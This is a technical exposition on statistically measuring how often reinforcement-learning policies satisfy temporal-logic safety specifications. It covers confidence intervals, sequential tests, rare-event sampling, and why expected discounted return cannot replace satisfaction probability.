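### Extra knowledge that makes infinite runs measurable

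The probability can be estimated for infinite runs if the evaluator knows something about the system besides the episodes. Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger (2019) state in *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* that unbounded properties cannot be analysed without such information. Statistical model checking means simulating a system and computing a confidence interval for the probability that it satisfies a property. PAC ("probably approximately correct") means that the interval contains the true value except with a small probability δ.

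The algorithm estimates the highest probability with which any policy can reach a given set of states. Evaluating a fixed policy is the special case in which each state has only one action. The algorithm also applies to safety specifications, because violating one means reaching the monitor's Failed state.

In the setting with the least knowledge, which they call a black box, the evaluator needs only a number p_min that is no larger than any nonzero transition probability in the system. The number helps to decide when a run is going in circles. Suppose a robot has moved among the same few states for a long time. If some action there could lead out, it would do so with probability at least p_min each time, so the chance of trying it n times without seeing the exit is at most (1 − p_min)^n. The algorithm keeps sampling until this chance is below a chosen δ, which takes

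n ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − p_min)

tries of each action in each of those states. With p_min = 1/3 and δ = 0.1, six tries are enough. After that the algorithm can treat the loop as permanent and stop the simulation.

For the patrolling robot, p_min can't be above 0.0001, and with δ = 0.05 the formula gives nearly 30,000 tries of each action. An evaluator who wrongly assumed p_min = 0.001 would stop after 2,995 tries and would miss a hazard with probability 0.0001 about 74 percent of the time. The guarantee therefore depends on p_min not being set too high. Ashok and colleagues think such a bound is often available, for example from known reaction rates in chemistry or from a model's source code.

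Besides detecting loops, the algorithm bounds the probability of reaching the target. In one example, an action leads to the target or to a dead end with probability 0.5 each. After five tries, four of which hit the dead end, a Hoeffding bound guarantees only that the dead end has a probability of at least 0.32. The algorithm assigns all the remaining probability to the target, so the upper bound on reaching it is 0.68. After 500 tries, the interval is roughly 0.45 to 0.55. An earlier algorithm with the same kind of guarantee would have needed more than a billion steps before its first update.

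Ashok and colleagues tested their algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 benchmark models with 7 to 83,153 states. When it treated the models as black boxes, the algorithm narrowed the interval for the probability to a width below 0.1 on six of them and made no progress on five. They then gave the algorithm the number of possible successors for each action, but not their probabilities. This "grey box" version reached a width below 0.01 on 15 of the 16 models.

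These methods suit small models better than they suit most learning agents. They count visits to individual states, and a robot that sees camera images may never observe exactly the same state twice. A learned policy can also give some actions a tiny but positive probability, so the chain produced by fixing the policy may have a much smaller p_min than the environment.

Random stopping removes the truncation error from a discounted return, but it does not remove the difficulty of estimating the probability of satisfying a specification. Ashok and colleagues discuss an earlier method that stops each run with some probability per step and reweights the results. To guarantee that this method converges, the evaluator must know how quickly the process settles into its long-run behaviour, and computing this is as hard as the original problem.

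### Formulas about future probabilities

So far each episode has had a verdict of its own, even if truncation sometimes hides it. PCTL allows formulas for which this fails, because a probability can appear inside another probability. Hamel-De le Court, Ohlmann and Belardinelli, in *SC2*, test a safe learning algorithm on the formula

P≥q [ G P≥0.6 [ G ¬unsafe ] ]

with q set to 0.5 and 0.9. The inner part, P≥0.6 [G ¬unsafe], is true of a state if the agent, starting there, has at least a 60 percent chance of staying safe forever. They suggest that a state where this is false might call for a human to take over. The whole formula then means that, with probability at least q, the agent never enters a state that calls for a takeover.

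An episode that passes through a state shows one outcome from that state, not the probabilities of all the possible outcomes. In *Synthesis of Safety Specifications for Probabilistic Systems* (Ohlmann, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2025), a formula that starts with P≥q applies to a state, and its truth depends on the probabilities of all the paths that begin there.

Suppose instead that a gust in the yard pushes the robot onto a steep slope with probability 0.2, that a robot on the slope falls with probability 0.5, and that the rest of the route is harmless. The robot then falls with probability 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10, so P≥0.9 [G ¬fallen] is true. But once on the slope, it stays upright with probability only 0.5, which is below the required 0.6. It avoids the slope with probability 0.8, so the nested formula with q = 0.9 is false.

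One trip in ten goes over the slope and ends well. Such a trip has the same labels as a harmless one but violates the inner requirement. Falls are easier to judge because once the robot has fallen, its probability of never falling is zero, so any trip with a fall violates the formula. An ordinary monitor would therefore detect only the trips with falls, which are half of the bad trips.

To catch the rest, the evaluator has to estimate the inner probability at the visited states:

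1. Run an episode and save every state it visits.
2. Restart the simulator from each saved state m times, and compute the fraction of these runs that stay safe.
3. Score the episode 1 if the fraction is at least 0.6 at every visited state, and 0 otherwise.
4. Repeat for n episodes, average the scores and compare the average with q.

This takes a lot of computation. With 100 episodes, 20 states in each and 100 restarts per state, it requires 200,000 inner runs, although the evaluator can reuse the result whenever a state comes up again. It also requires a simulator that can start from any state, so it doesn't work on a physical robot. If the policy depends on the history, each restart must also restore the policy's memory.

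Errors in the inner estimates don't average out, because each estimate is compared with a threshold. If a state's true safety is 0.62 and the threshold is 0.6, an estimate from 100 restarts falls below the threshold about 30 percent of the time. If an episode visits 20 such states and the errors are independent, the chance that all 20 pass is less than one in a thousand, even though the episode should score 1. Running more outer episodes would not correct this error. With 10,000 restarts per state, nearly all such episodes would get the right score. The inner runs also have to stop at some point, so the hazard problem affects them too.

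### Measuring how narrowly an episode passed

A verdict of 1 or 0 treats a near miss like a comfortable success. For specifications about measured quantities, such as distances or angles, a robustness score adds the missing detail. It comes from signal temporal logic (STL), a relative of LTL in which the basic facts are inequalities and the temporal operators have time windows. Jones, Aksaray and colleagues (2015), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Specifications via Reinforcement Learning*, give the rules for computing it:

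- For an inequality such as "tilt < 30 degrees", the score is the margin, which is 30 minus the tilt.
- For "and", it's the smaller of the two scores, and for "or" the larger.
- For "always", it's the smallest score within the time window, and for "eventually" the largest.

An episode's score is positive if it satisfied the specification and negative if it didn't. Suppose the specification is that a robot's tilt always stays below 30 degrees. If the tilts in an episode are 12, 18, 29 and 15 degrees, the margins are 18, 12, 1 and 15, and the score is the smallest margin, 1. An episode with a largest tilt of 12 degrees scores 18. Both episodes count as 1 in the satisfaction rate.

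In an example from Jones and colleagues, a robot must visit certain regions of a map within 4 time units. One path goes through the middle of a region and scores 0.3, while another only crosses a corner and scores 0.05.

The time windows also determine how long an episode has to be. Jones and colleagues compute a "horizon length" for each formula, which is the number of measurements needed to decide whether it is satisfied. For the map example, the horizon length is 4. The full mission repeats the requirement for 100 time units, so an episode of a little over 100 steps is always long enough to decide whether the mission was satisfied.

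Each of two experiments in the paper compares a policy trained to maximise the probability of satisfaction with one trained to maximise average robustness, using 500 trials of each. In the easier task, the robot had to reach a blue region within 20 time units and then stay out of blue regions for a few steps. Both policies satisfied the specification in every trial, and their mean robustness was similar, at 0.229 and 0.262.

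In the harder task, the robot had to keep visiting a blue and a green region every 4 time units. The policy trained for probability never succeeded, with a mean robustness of −0.643, while the policy trained for robustness always did, with a mean of 0.105. Jones and colleagues explain that a run that almost succeeds gets no reward under the first objective, so the learner searches more or less at random until it succeeds. With unlimited training, the policy trained for probability should succeed at least as often as the other. Likewise, in evaluation, if two policies both have a satisfaction rate of 0, only the robustness scores can show that one of them nearly satisfies the specification.

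The robustness score for a specification that combines a tilt limit with a distance to the goal is the smaller of a number in degrees and a number in metres, so it depends on the units unless the evaluator rescales them. Wide margins in most episodes can also outweigh a few failures in the average, so the lowest scores in the batch are more informative than the mean.

A small margin doesn't necessarily mean a high risk. A train passes within centimetres of the platform every day and almost never touches it, because the rails allow so little variation, while on ice a margin of a metre may not be enough. Robustness measures how much the signal would have to change for the episode to fail, but only the satisfaction rate measures how often such changes happen.

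## How many episodes does a trustworthy satisfaction estimate need?

An empirical satisfaction rate is estimated from samples, so it needs an error bar. The number of episodes needed depends on the precision and confidence required and on how rare violations are. With an efficient method, about 10,000 episodes are always enough to get within 0.01 of the true probability at 95 percent confidence. Showing that violations are rarer than 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 episodes with no violations, and showing that they are rarer than 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

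These figures treat episodes like tosses of a biased coin. If each of n independent episodes violates the specification with probability p, the number of violations, k, follows the binomial distribution:

Pr(k violations) = (n choose k) p^k (1 − p)^(n−k)

Every episode must therefore have fresh randomness, and the policy must stay the same throughout.

### Why the usual error bar fails near 0 and 1

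The textbook 95 percent interval for a proportion p̂ = k/n is the normal or Wald interval, p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂)/n), which is based on a bell curve. It works tolerably for the short route, where falls are common. On the long route, it shrinks to a single point in the 61 percent of 100-trip batches that contain no fall, just as the interval for the return did. It therefore contains the true fall probability of 0.005 in only 39 percent of batches. With 1,000 trips per batch, coverage is still only 87 percent.

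The formula estimates the spread from p̂, so a batch that happens to have few falls also gets an interval that is too narrow. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call the interval's coverage "chaotic" and warn against trusting the usual textbook rules for when the interval is safe to use.

### Three alternatives

Hoeffding's inequality, which gave an interval for the return, also works here. A verdict is either 0 or 1, so the range is 1, and an error of at most ε with confidence 1 − δ takes

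n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

episodes. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, that is 18,445. The formula is simple but wasteful because it ignores how rare violations are.

The Clopper–Pearson interval uses the binomial distribution. Its upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer violations would have a probability of only δ/2, and its lower limit is the value at which k or more would have that probability. Software computes both limits from the Beta distribution. The interval contains the true value with at least the stated confidence for every p and every n. Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards* that the interval needs at most 9,701 episodes for an error of 0.01, about half of Hoeffding's number. It needs the most when half the episodes are violations.

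The Wilson interval keeps the bell curve but computes the spread from each candidate value of p instead of from p̂. It contains every p for which |p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n). With z = 1.96, its limits are

( p̂ + z²/2n ± z √( p̂(1 − p̂)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / (1 + z²/n)

The table gives 95 percent intervals for the probability of never falling:

| Method | 88 of 100 trips safe | 100 of 100 safe | 995 of 1,000 safe |
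|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.816 to 0.944 | 1 to 1 | 0.991 to 0.999 |
| Wilson | 0.802 to 0.930 | 0.963 to 1 | 0.988 to 0.998 |
| Clopper–Pearson | 0.800 to 0.936 | 0.964 to 1 | 0.988 to 0.998 |
| Hoeffding | 0.744 to 1 | 0.864 to 1 | 0.952 to 1 |

Brown and colleagues recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, along with an interval based on the Beta distribution, but Budde and colleagues call Wilson unsound because its coverage reaches 95 percent only on average over all values of p. Average coverage is a reasonable standard for opinion polls, where p may be anywhere, but safe policies all have p close to 0. With a one-sided Wilson limit, an evaluator can conclude that p is below 0.01 after 268 trips without a fall. But a route with p = 0.01 gets through 268 trips without a fall 6.8 percent of the time, which is more than the 5 percent allowed. Clopper–Pearson is better for safety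 claims, and any statistics package can compute it.

*CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) applies Clopper–Pearson limits to policies trained on Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated robot tasks with hazards, using 10,000 episodes for each policy and noise setting. One policy never exceeded its safety budget, which gives an upper limit of 0.04 percent on its probability of doing so. Another failed in 4.6 percent of episodes, counting both safety failures and unfinished tasks, and its upper limit is 5.1 percent. If the maximum allowed failure rate is 5 percent, this policy doesn't pass, even though its observed rate is lower.

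The same number of episodes gives a much looser limit on the mean reward than on the failure probability. GS and colleagues calculate the reward limit using Hoeffding's inequality with a range of about 20,000. One policy has a mean reward of 26.45 with a lower limit of −273.54, and an observed failure rate of 0.109 with an upper limit of 0.116.

### When no episode is a violation

A safety claim needs only an upper limit on p, so the whole 5 percent error can go to one side. If no violation occurs in n episodes, the limit follows from a short calculation. A policy with violation probability p gets through n episodes without a violation with probability (1 − p)^n. Setting this to at most 0.05 gives

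n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p)

Observing 299 episodes without a violation supports the claim that p is below 0.01, and observing 2,995 supports the claim that p is below 0.001. The upper limit on p after n episodes without a violation is about 3/n.

The evaluator can plan to tolerate some violations, but will then need more episodes. Showing that p is below 0.01 takes 473 episodes if one violation is allowed and 628 if two are.

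A policy can be good enough and still fail such a test. The long route has a fall probability of 0.005, but it gets through 299 trips without a fall only 22 percent of the time. After a single fall in 299 trips, we would need a larger test to tell whether the route is safe.

Choosing a policy by its test result also invalidates the calculation. Suppose training has produced 20 versions of a policy, all with p = 0.01, and each gets 299 test episodes. The chance that at least one version has a perfect record is 64 percent, and that version's result would mostly reflect luck. *Safe Approximate Nonlinear Model Predictive Control Without Expert Demonstrations* (2026) avoids this problem by fixing its neural controller before drawing the test episodes, which are independent of both training and model selection. An evaluator can likewise choose a version first and then test it on new episodes, or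 divide the 5 percent error among the 20 versions, in which case each needs 597 clean episodes.

### Testing the long route against 0.99

Suppose the robot's owner requires evidence that the probability of never falling is above 0.99. In 1,000 trips on the long route, the robot falls 5 times, so the observed satisfaction rate is 0.995. A route with a fall probability of exactly 0.01, which just misses the requirement, would have 5 or fewer falls in 1,000 trips with probability 0.066. This is above 0.05, so the result doesn't establish the claim at 95 percent confidence. Equivalently, the one-sided 95 percent Clopper–Pearson upper limit on the fall probability is about 0.0105, which is above 0.01.

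With 10 falls in 2,000 trips, the satisfaction rate is the same, but the evidence is stronger. The borderline route would do this well with probability 0.011, and the upper limit drops to about 0.0085. This result establishes the claim, provided the evaluator chose 2,000 trips in advance.

The evaluator can also calculate beforehand how likely a policy is to pass a test. The long route meets the requirement, but it has only a 44 percent chance of passing a test of 1,000 trips. The chance rises to 79 percent with 2,000 trips and 92 percent with 3,000. The closer a policy's true probability is to the requirement, the more episodes the evaluator needs to tell whether the policy meets it.

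### Why extending a test is an error

The 5 percent error limit applies to a single test, and each further test gives an unsafe policy another chance to pass by luck. The limit therefore doesn't cover running another 1,000 trips and testing again after seeing 5 falls in the first 1,000.

An evaluator who wants to show that p is below 0.01 might start with 299 trips and allow no falls. If the route fails, he extends the test to 473 trips, where one fall is allowed, and if it fails again, to 628, where two are allowed. Each test is valid on its own, but a route with p = 0.01 passes at least one of the three with probability 0.093, almost twice the stated error. With only two tests, at 1,000 and 2,000 trips, the probability is 0.056. If the evaluator keeps extending the test without limit, such a route is certain to pass eventually.

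Stopping as soon as the interval is narrow enough causes a similar problem. Budde and colleagues show that this invalidates even the Clopper–Pearson guarantee, because the interval's width depends on the same data as the estimate. In their survey of statistical model checking tools, only two of the ten that set the sample size automatically used a sound method by default.

The evaluator can check the results more than once if he plans for it. If he allows a 2.5 percent chance of error at 1,000 trips and another 2.5 percent at 2,000, the total chance of error is at most 5 percent. Under this plan, 5 falls in 1,000 trips would not pass, but 10 in 2,000 would. A confidence sequence lets him check as often as he likes, because it is a series of intervals that, with the stated confidence, all contain the true value. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision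 Processes* (2026) applies them to the kind of model used here.

### Wald's sequential test

Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test allows a look after every episode. The evaluator names two fall probabilities, one that is clearly acceptable and one that is not. For the long route, these could be 0.005 and 0.01. The test keeps a running ratio of how well the two values explain the results:

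1. Start with a ratio of 1.
2. After a safe trip, multiply it by 0.995/0.99, which is about 1.005.
3. After a fall, multiply it by 0.005/0.01 = 0.5.
4. Accept the route if the ratio reaches 20, reject it if the ratio drops to 1/20, and otherwise run another trip.

If there are no falls, the route passes after 595 trips. Each fall raises the number of safe trips needed by about 138, and five falls in the first 90 trips are enough to reject the route. After 5 falls in 1,000 trips, the ratio is 4.7, so the test continues. After 10 falls in 2,000 trips, the ratio is 22, which is enough to accept. The evaluator may continue past 1,000 trips because the stopping rule already accounts for continued testing.

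The error limit holds because the ratio doesn't grow on average when a route is unacceptable. If the fall probability is 0.01, the next trip multiplies the ratio by an expected factor of 0.99 × (0.995/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.5 = 1. A quantity that starts at 1, is never negative and doesn't grow on average has at most a 1/20 chance of ever reaching 20. The same argument limits the chance of rejecting a route with a fall probability of 0.005.

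The test needs fewer than 2,000 trips on average when the true probability equals either of the two named values, while a fixed-size test with the same error limits needs about 3,100. If the true probability lies between the two values, in the indifference region, the test may return either verdict. Moving the values closer together makes the test stricter but longer. The test gives only a verdict, so an evaluator who wants to publish an estimate with an interval needs another method.

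### The Bayesian estimate

A Bayesian evaluator represents the unknown satisfaction probability as a distribution and updates it as results come in. *Synthesizing Safe Policies under Probabilistic Constraints with Reinforcement Learning* (Belzner and Wirsing, 2021) starts from a uniform prior, in which every value between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. After s satisfying episodes and v violations, the distribution is Beta(s + 1, v + 1). The evaluator's confidence that the policy meets the requirement is the share of this distribution above the required probability.

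For the long route and a requirement of 0.99, this confidence is 0.934 after 5 falls in 1,000 trips and 0.990 after 10 in 2,000. With no falls, it reaches 0.95 after 298 trips, one fewer than the 299 calculated earlier. The answers are close because a uniform prior has little influence once there are hundreds of results.

Belzner and Wirsing build a checking procedure on this. After each episode, it updates the confidence that the policy meets the requirement. It accepts the policy when this confidence reaches a chosen level and rejects the policy when the confidence that it violates the requirement reaches that level. In their experiments, the required probabilities are 0.85 and 0.9, and the confidence level is 0.98.

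The procedure checks the results after every episode. If policies' satisfaction probabilities were spread evenly between 0 and 1, a confidence level of 0.95 would still mean that at most 5 percent of accepted policies were unsafe. That limit does not hold for each individual policy. If the evaluator requires a satisfaction probability of 0.99 at a confidence level of 0.95 and applies only the acceptance rule, a route with a fall probability of 0.01 would pass within 628 trips more than 9 percent of the time. Much the same happens when the evaluator keeps extending an ordinary test.

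When the procedure includes the rejection rule, the uniform prior causes a different problem for strict requirements. It gives only a 0.01 probability that a policy's satisfaction probability is above 0.99, so at a confidence level of 0.95 the procedure would reject every policy after its first episode, even a policy that always satisfies the specification. This doesn't happen at the settings Belzner and Wirsing used, but a requirement of 0.99 would need a different prior or a minimum number of episodes before rejection.

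### Neural policies as black boxes

These methods can all be used without knowing how the policy works. This is convenient for neural networks, whose behaviour over a whole episode is very hard to analyse from their weights. *Deep Statistical Model Checking* describes a technique that uses the network only to choose actions. A program gives the network the current state, simulates the next step using the action it returns, and repeats this until the episode ends. The program estimates the probability of success from many such episodes.

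The test task was Racetrack, a grid on which a vehicle must reach a finish line without hitting a wall. The researchers estimated the chance of finishing safely from each cell of the track and drew the results as a heat map. On one map, 20,000 more training episodes slightly raised the average return but left an area near the start from which the vehicle finished less than a quarter of the time. An average over all starting points can hide such an area. This level of detail requires a separate batch of episodes for every cell.

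Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* that the technique treats the network as a black box but still requires a formal model of the environment. Most learning environments are ordinary simulators without one. PyDSMC, the 2025 tool by Gros and colleagues that also computes intervals for returns, needs only the Gymnasium interface. The user can define a property by writing a short function that checks a finished episode.

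PyDSMC chooses the statistical method based on the type of property. For a fixed number of episodes, it defaults to the normal interval for probabilities and, for means, to Student's t interval, which adjusts the normal interval for small samples. If the user asks for a sound method, it uses Clopper–Pearson for probabilities and DKW for means with known limits. Gros and colleagues found that Clopper–Pearson needed about twice as many runs as the normal interval at the tool's default settings, but they recommend sound methods for safety-critical uses.

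That option is worth switching on for any satisfaction probability, because the default fails when violations are rare, as they are under good policies. In one PyDSMC test, an agent had to cross a grid with moving obstacles. The estimated collision probability met the precision target after 1,000 episodes, with a final interval of 0.0 to 0.0 after rounding. If 1,000 episodes contain no collision, the normal interval has zero width, while the one-sided Clopper–Pearson upper limit is 0.003. The difference can also matter when some violations occur. A simulated running robot ended 0.9 percent of its episodes with a negative return, and PyDSMC gave an interval from 0.0049 to 0.0131. Those figures are consistent with 18 such episodes in 2,000, for which Clopper–Pearson gives about 0.0053 to 0.0142.

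The experiments also show why it helps to measure several properties at once. The agent on the grid almost never collided, but it reached the goal in only 49 percent of episodes, and its episodes averaged 112 of a possible 144 steps. Gros and colleagues conclude that it often stood still until time ran out. They also ran separate evaluation episodes throughout training and found that the usual training curves mostly lay outside the resulting confidence intervals.

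### Violations too rare to count

An estimate with an error of 0.01 is of little use for a policy that fails once in a million episodes. For rare events, a better target is a relative error, such as 10 percent of the true value. If the failure probability is p, ordinary sampling needs about 100/p episodes to reach a standard error of that size, which is 100 million for p = 10⁻⁶. Importance sampling and splitting can reduce this number greatly, but both require control over the simulator.

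Suppose the robot has to cross three icy patches. It slips independently on each with probability 0.01, and falls only if it slips on all three. It therefore falls with probability 0.01³ = 10⁻⁶.

Importance sampling makes dangerous events more common in the simulator and corrects for this afterwards. If the evaluator raises each slip probability from 0.01 to 0.5, one episode in eight ends in a fall on average. Each fall counts as (0.01/0.5)³ = 0.000008 instead of 1, because it is that much less likely in the original system. Episodes without a fall count as 0, so the expected average over all episodes is 0.125 × 0.000008 = 10⁻⁶, the correct value. About 700 episodes are enough for a standard error of 10 percent of that value.

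This works only if the evaluator knows how falls happen. Suppose the robot can also fall because its motor fails, with probability 10⁻⁵, and the evaluator hasn't considered this. The true fall probability is then about 11 × 10⁻⁶. But 700 episodes will probably include no motor failure, so the estimate will be close to 10⁻⁶, with a misleadingly small error bar. Long episodes cause another problem because each episode's weight is the product of the corrections at every step. If a slip is possible at each of 1,000 steps and the evaluator doubles its probability from 0.01 to 0.02, the weights become so uneven that 1,000 episodes give an estimate about as precise as 6 ordinary ones would.

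Splitting leaves the probabilities unchanged and restarts the simulator from dangerous situations. The evaluator runs 10,000 episodes up to the first patch, and about 100 slip. The evaluator saves the states of those 100 episodes and starts 10,000 new runs from them, of which about 100 slip on the second patch. A third round does the same for the last patch. Multiplying the three fractions gives 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶, with a relative standard error of about 17 percent. This takes 30,000 partial runs, while ordinary sampling would need about 33 million full episodes for the same precision.

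Splitting works only if the failure develops through the chosen stages. A sudden motor failure doesn't begin with a slip, so splitting would miss it too. Runs that start from the same saved state are not independent. If only three episodes slip on the first patch, all later runs trace back to those three, and a binomial interval that treats the runs as separate trials can be far too narrow. Repeating the whole procedure several times and comparing the results gives a more reliable error estimate.

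## Why can neither metric replace the other?

A robot trained only for expected discounted return takes the icy route, while one trained only to satisfy G ¬fallen stands still, and the robot's owner presumably wants neither outcome.

The return doesn't show how dangerous a policy is. The long route has a return of 0.461 and a fall probability of 0.005. A 5-step route with a fall probability of 0.40 would have a return of 0.60 × 0.774 ≈ 0.464, so anyone who saw only the returns would rate the 5-step route slightly higher.

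A better specification solves part of the problem with using satisfaction probability alone. Under ¬fallen U goal, which requires the robot to reach the goal without falling first, standing still has a satisfaction probability of 0, the short route 0.90 and the long route 0.995. But a 19-step route, four steps longer than the long route and with the same fall probability of 0.005, would also have a satisfaction probability of 0.995. The expected discounted return does distinguish these two routes, at 0.461 for the long route and 0.375 for the 19-step route.

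One could add a deadline to the specification. "Arrive within 15 steps without falling" rules out the 19-step route, but it treats an arrival at step 6 and an arrival at step 15 as equally good. The discounted return takes every deadline into account. In the yard, where the only reward is 1 on arrival,

J(π) = Σ (1 − γ) γ^k Pr(the robot arrives by step k), summed over k = 0, 1, 2, …

This is a weighted average of the probabilities of meeting each possible deadline. We can't work out the average from just one of these probabilities, or any one of them from the average.

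### A penalty for falling

The obvious reply is to put the specification into the reward. Suppose the robot loses λ points when it falls, and that falls happen at step 3 on the short route and at step 8 on the long one. The returns become

short route: 0.90 × 0.95⁵ − 0.10 × 0.95³ × λ ≈ 0.696 − 0.0857λ

long route: 0.995 × 0.95¹⁵ − 0.005 × 0.95⁸ × λ ≈ 0.461 − 0.0033λ

and standing still has a return of 0 whatever the penalty is.

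| Penalty λ | Short route | Long route | Stand still | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.696 | 0.461 | 0 | Short route |
| 1 | 0.611 | 0.458 | 0 | Short route |
| 10 | −0.161 | 0.428 | 0 | Long route |
| 200 | −16.45 | −0.202 | 0 | Stand still |

The long route has the highest expected discounted return when the penalty λ is between about 2.9 and 139, and standing still has the highest when λ is above about 139. This range is wide enough that a designer might well choose a penalty within it by guessing.

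But the range of λ depends on the fall probabilities. Suppose the owner allows a fall probability of at most 0.01, and the true probability on the short route is 0.02 instead of 0.10. The short route is still too dangerous, but the long route now scores higher only if λ is above about 21.5, so with a penalty of 10 the robot crosses the ice. Now suppose instead that the long route has a fall probability of 0.01, which is just acceptable. Standing still then scores highest if λ is above about 69, so with a penalty of 100 the robot doesn't move.

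In general, the long route beats the short one when

λ > (difference in return without the penalty) / (difference in discounted fall probability)

To calculate this threshold, the designer needs the fall probabilities, which the evaluation was supposed to measure. The designer can also find λ by trial and error, training with some value, estimating the fall probability from fresh episodes, and then adjusting λ. Algorithms that enforce a cost budget often do something similar automatically. This approach can work well, but it relies on measuring safety separately from the return.

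Jothimurugan, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe the same difficulty in *Specification-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, using the example of a warehouse robot that moves boxes. Its designer has to choose the size of the collision penalty relative to the reward for moving a box, and this choice affects what the robot learns. They argue that designing rewards mixes up the problem of stating what the agent should do with the problem of giving it feedback that helps it learn.

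Some good policies are not the unique best choice at any penalty. With a fall limit of 0.01, the best mixture of the three policies takes the short route once in 19 trips. But the robot maximises its return by always taking the short route if the penalty is below the threshold of 2.9, and by never taking it if the penalty is above. At the threshold, every mixture of the two routes has the same return, so return can't be used to pick out the one-in-19 mixture.

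In constrained problems, the optimal policy often depends on where the agent starts. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) gives an example with two states and no randomness in the environment. Apart from special cases, its only optimal policy is randomised, and the optimal action probabilities depend on how often the agent starts in each state. Without a constraint, there is always a single policy that is optimal from every starting state.

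### Rewards built from a specification

A designer can derive the reward from the formula instead of guessing a penalty. This is easy if the specification has a deadline. Jothimurugan and colleagues give a reward of 1 after the last step, H, if the episode satisfied the specification, and 0 otherwise. The expected discounted return is then γ^H, a constant, times the satisfaction probability, so the same policies maximise both.

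In the yard, giving the reward at step 20 makes the long route rank above the short one, as calculated earlier. But the 15-step and 19-step routes are tied again, because the return is now a rescaled satisfaction probability.

Endless tasks need a different construction because there is no last step at which to pay the reward. Hasanbeig, Kantaros and colleagues (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Control Synthesis with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, use a Büchi automaton, which accepts a run if the run keeps returning to certain states. Suppose the patrolling robot must visit both its charger and the gate infinitely often. The method works as follows:

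1. Translate the formula into an automaton with one set of accepting states for the charger and one for the gate.
2. Run the automaton alongside the environment, and let the agent observe both its own position and the automaton's state.
3. Pay a fixed reward r when the robot visits the charger or the gate, whichever it still owes.
4. Pay nothing for visiting the same place again until the robot has been to the other one.

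The last rule prevents the robot from collecting rewards by staying at the charger. An ordinary learning algorithm can then maximise the return.

Hasanbeig and colleagues state a theorem that, in an environment with finitely many states where the formula can be satisfied, the policy with the highest expected return also has the highest probability of satisfying it. Alur, Bansal and colleagues (2021) report in *A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* that this result can fail when the discount factor γ is strictly below 1. Hasanbeig and colleagues answer a published counterexample by pointing out that their algorithm runs in episodes and allows γ = 1.

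Discounting can favor a policy that is less likely to satisfy the specification. Suppose a robot only has to visit its charger infinitely often, and it receives a reward of r = 1 per visit, with γ = 0.99. If it always returns every 20 steps, its expected discounted return is about 4.49 and its satisfaction probability is 1. A second robot gets stuck at the start with probability 0.5 and otherwise returns every 10 steps. Its expected return is higher, at about 4.73, but its satisfaction probability is only 0.5.

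If γ = 1, any policy with a positive chance of visiting the charger infinitely often has an infinite expected return, so the return can't rank such policies. Cutting the episodes short makes the return finite, but the return then counts visits, so it is again higher for the robot that visits the charger more often.

These returns also can't be read as probabilities. The reward r can be any positive number, and doubling it doubles the return without changing the robot's behaviour. A policy can also earn rewards when its probability of satisfying the specification is 0, as one of Hasanbeig and colleagues' experiments shows. A robot on a 10-by-10 grid had to visit a target and a user infinitely often, among other things, and never hit an obstacle. Its controller executed the wrong action 20 percent of the time, so every trip between the two places carried some risk of a collision. Over an endless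 run a collision was certain, so the satisfaction probability was 0 for every policy. The algorithm could still learn from the rewards the robot collected before it crashed. It trained for 800,000 episodes, and a reader could not tell from the resulting return that the specification was impossible to satisfy.

### No reward works for every environment

A better-designed reward may not avoid these failures, because discounting is a problem for any specification of the form "eventually reach the target", as Jothimurugan and colleagues explain. In their example, the agent chooses between two options. The first leads to the target or to a dead end, with probability 0.5 each. The second leads to a waiting state, from which the agent moves to the target with probability ε at each step. The second option is the right choice because it reaches the target with probability 1.

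Suppose the agent gets a reward of 1 for every step it spends at the target, with γ = 0.95. The first option has an expected return of 9.5. The second option's expected return is 12.4 if ε is 0.1, but only 3.0 if ε is 0.01. The two returns are equal at ε = (1 − γ)/γ, which is about 0.053. A discount factor closer to 1 lowers this threshold, but for any γ below 1, a small enough ε makes the agent choose the wrong option.

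Alur and colleagues prove that changing the reward doesn't help, even if the reward can depend on the whole history of the run. Their proof uses a similar environment and assumes that the designer chooses the reward and γ without knowing the transition probabilities:

1. Suppose first that one action always leads to the target, while the other leads to a waiting state that the agent never leaves. A correct reward must give the first action a higher return, by some margin.
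2. Because of discounting, all rewards after some step t add up to less than half of this margin.
3. Now change the environment slightly. The agent leaves the waiting state for the target with a tiny probability at each step, so small that it will almost certainly still be waiting at step t. The first action now fails with a tiny probability.
4. Waiting is now the better choice, because the agent reaches the target with probability 1. But the returns have hardly changed, so the first action still has the higher return.

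They note that the same argument works for safety specifications such as "never fall".

This proof depends on discounting. Suppose instead that the agent gets a reward of 1 at every step after reaching the target, and the score is the long-run average reward. A run then scores 1 if it reaches the target and 0 if it doesn't, so the expected score equals the satisfaction probability. Alur and colleagues prove that this works for reaching a target and for avoiding unsafe states. It doesn't extend to visiting the charger infinitely often, at least if the same reward rule must work in every environment, because a run can visit the charger infinitely often but with such long gaps between visits that its average reward is low.

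Other constructions change the environment as well as the reward. In one that Alur and colleagues describe, every visit to an accepting state ends the run with probability 1 − λ, where λ is now a parameter just below 1, unrelated to the penalty. A run with infinitely many visits is certain to end this way eventually, while a run with only a few visits probably won't. The agent maximises its probability of ending this way, and if λ is close enough to 1, the resulting policy also has the highest probability of satisfying the specification.

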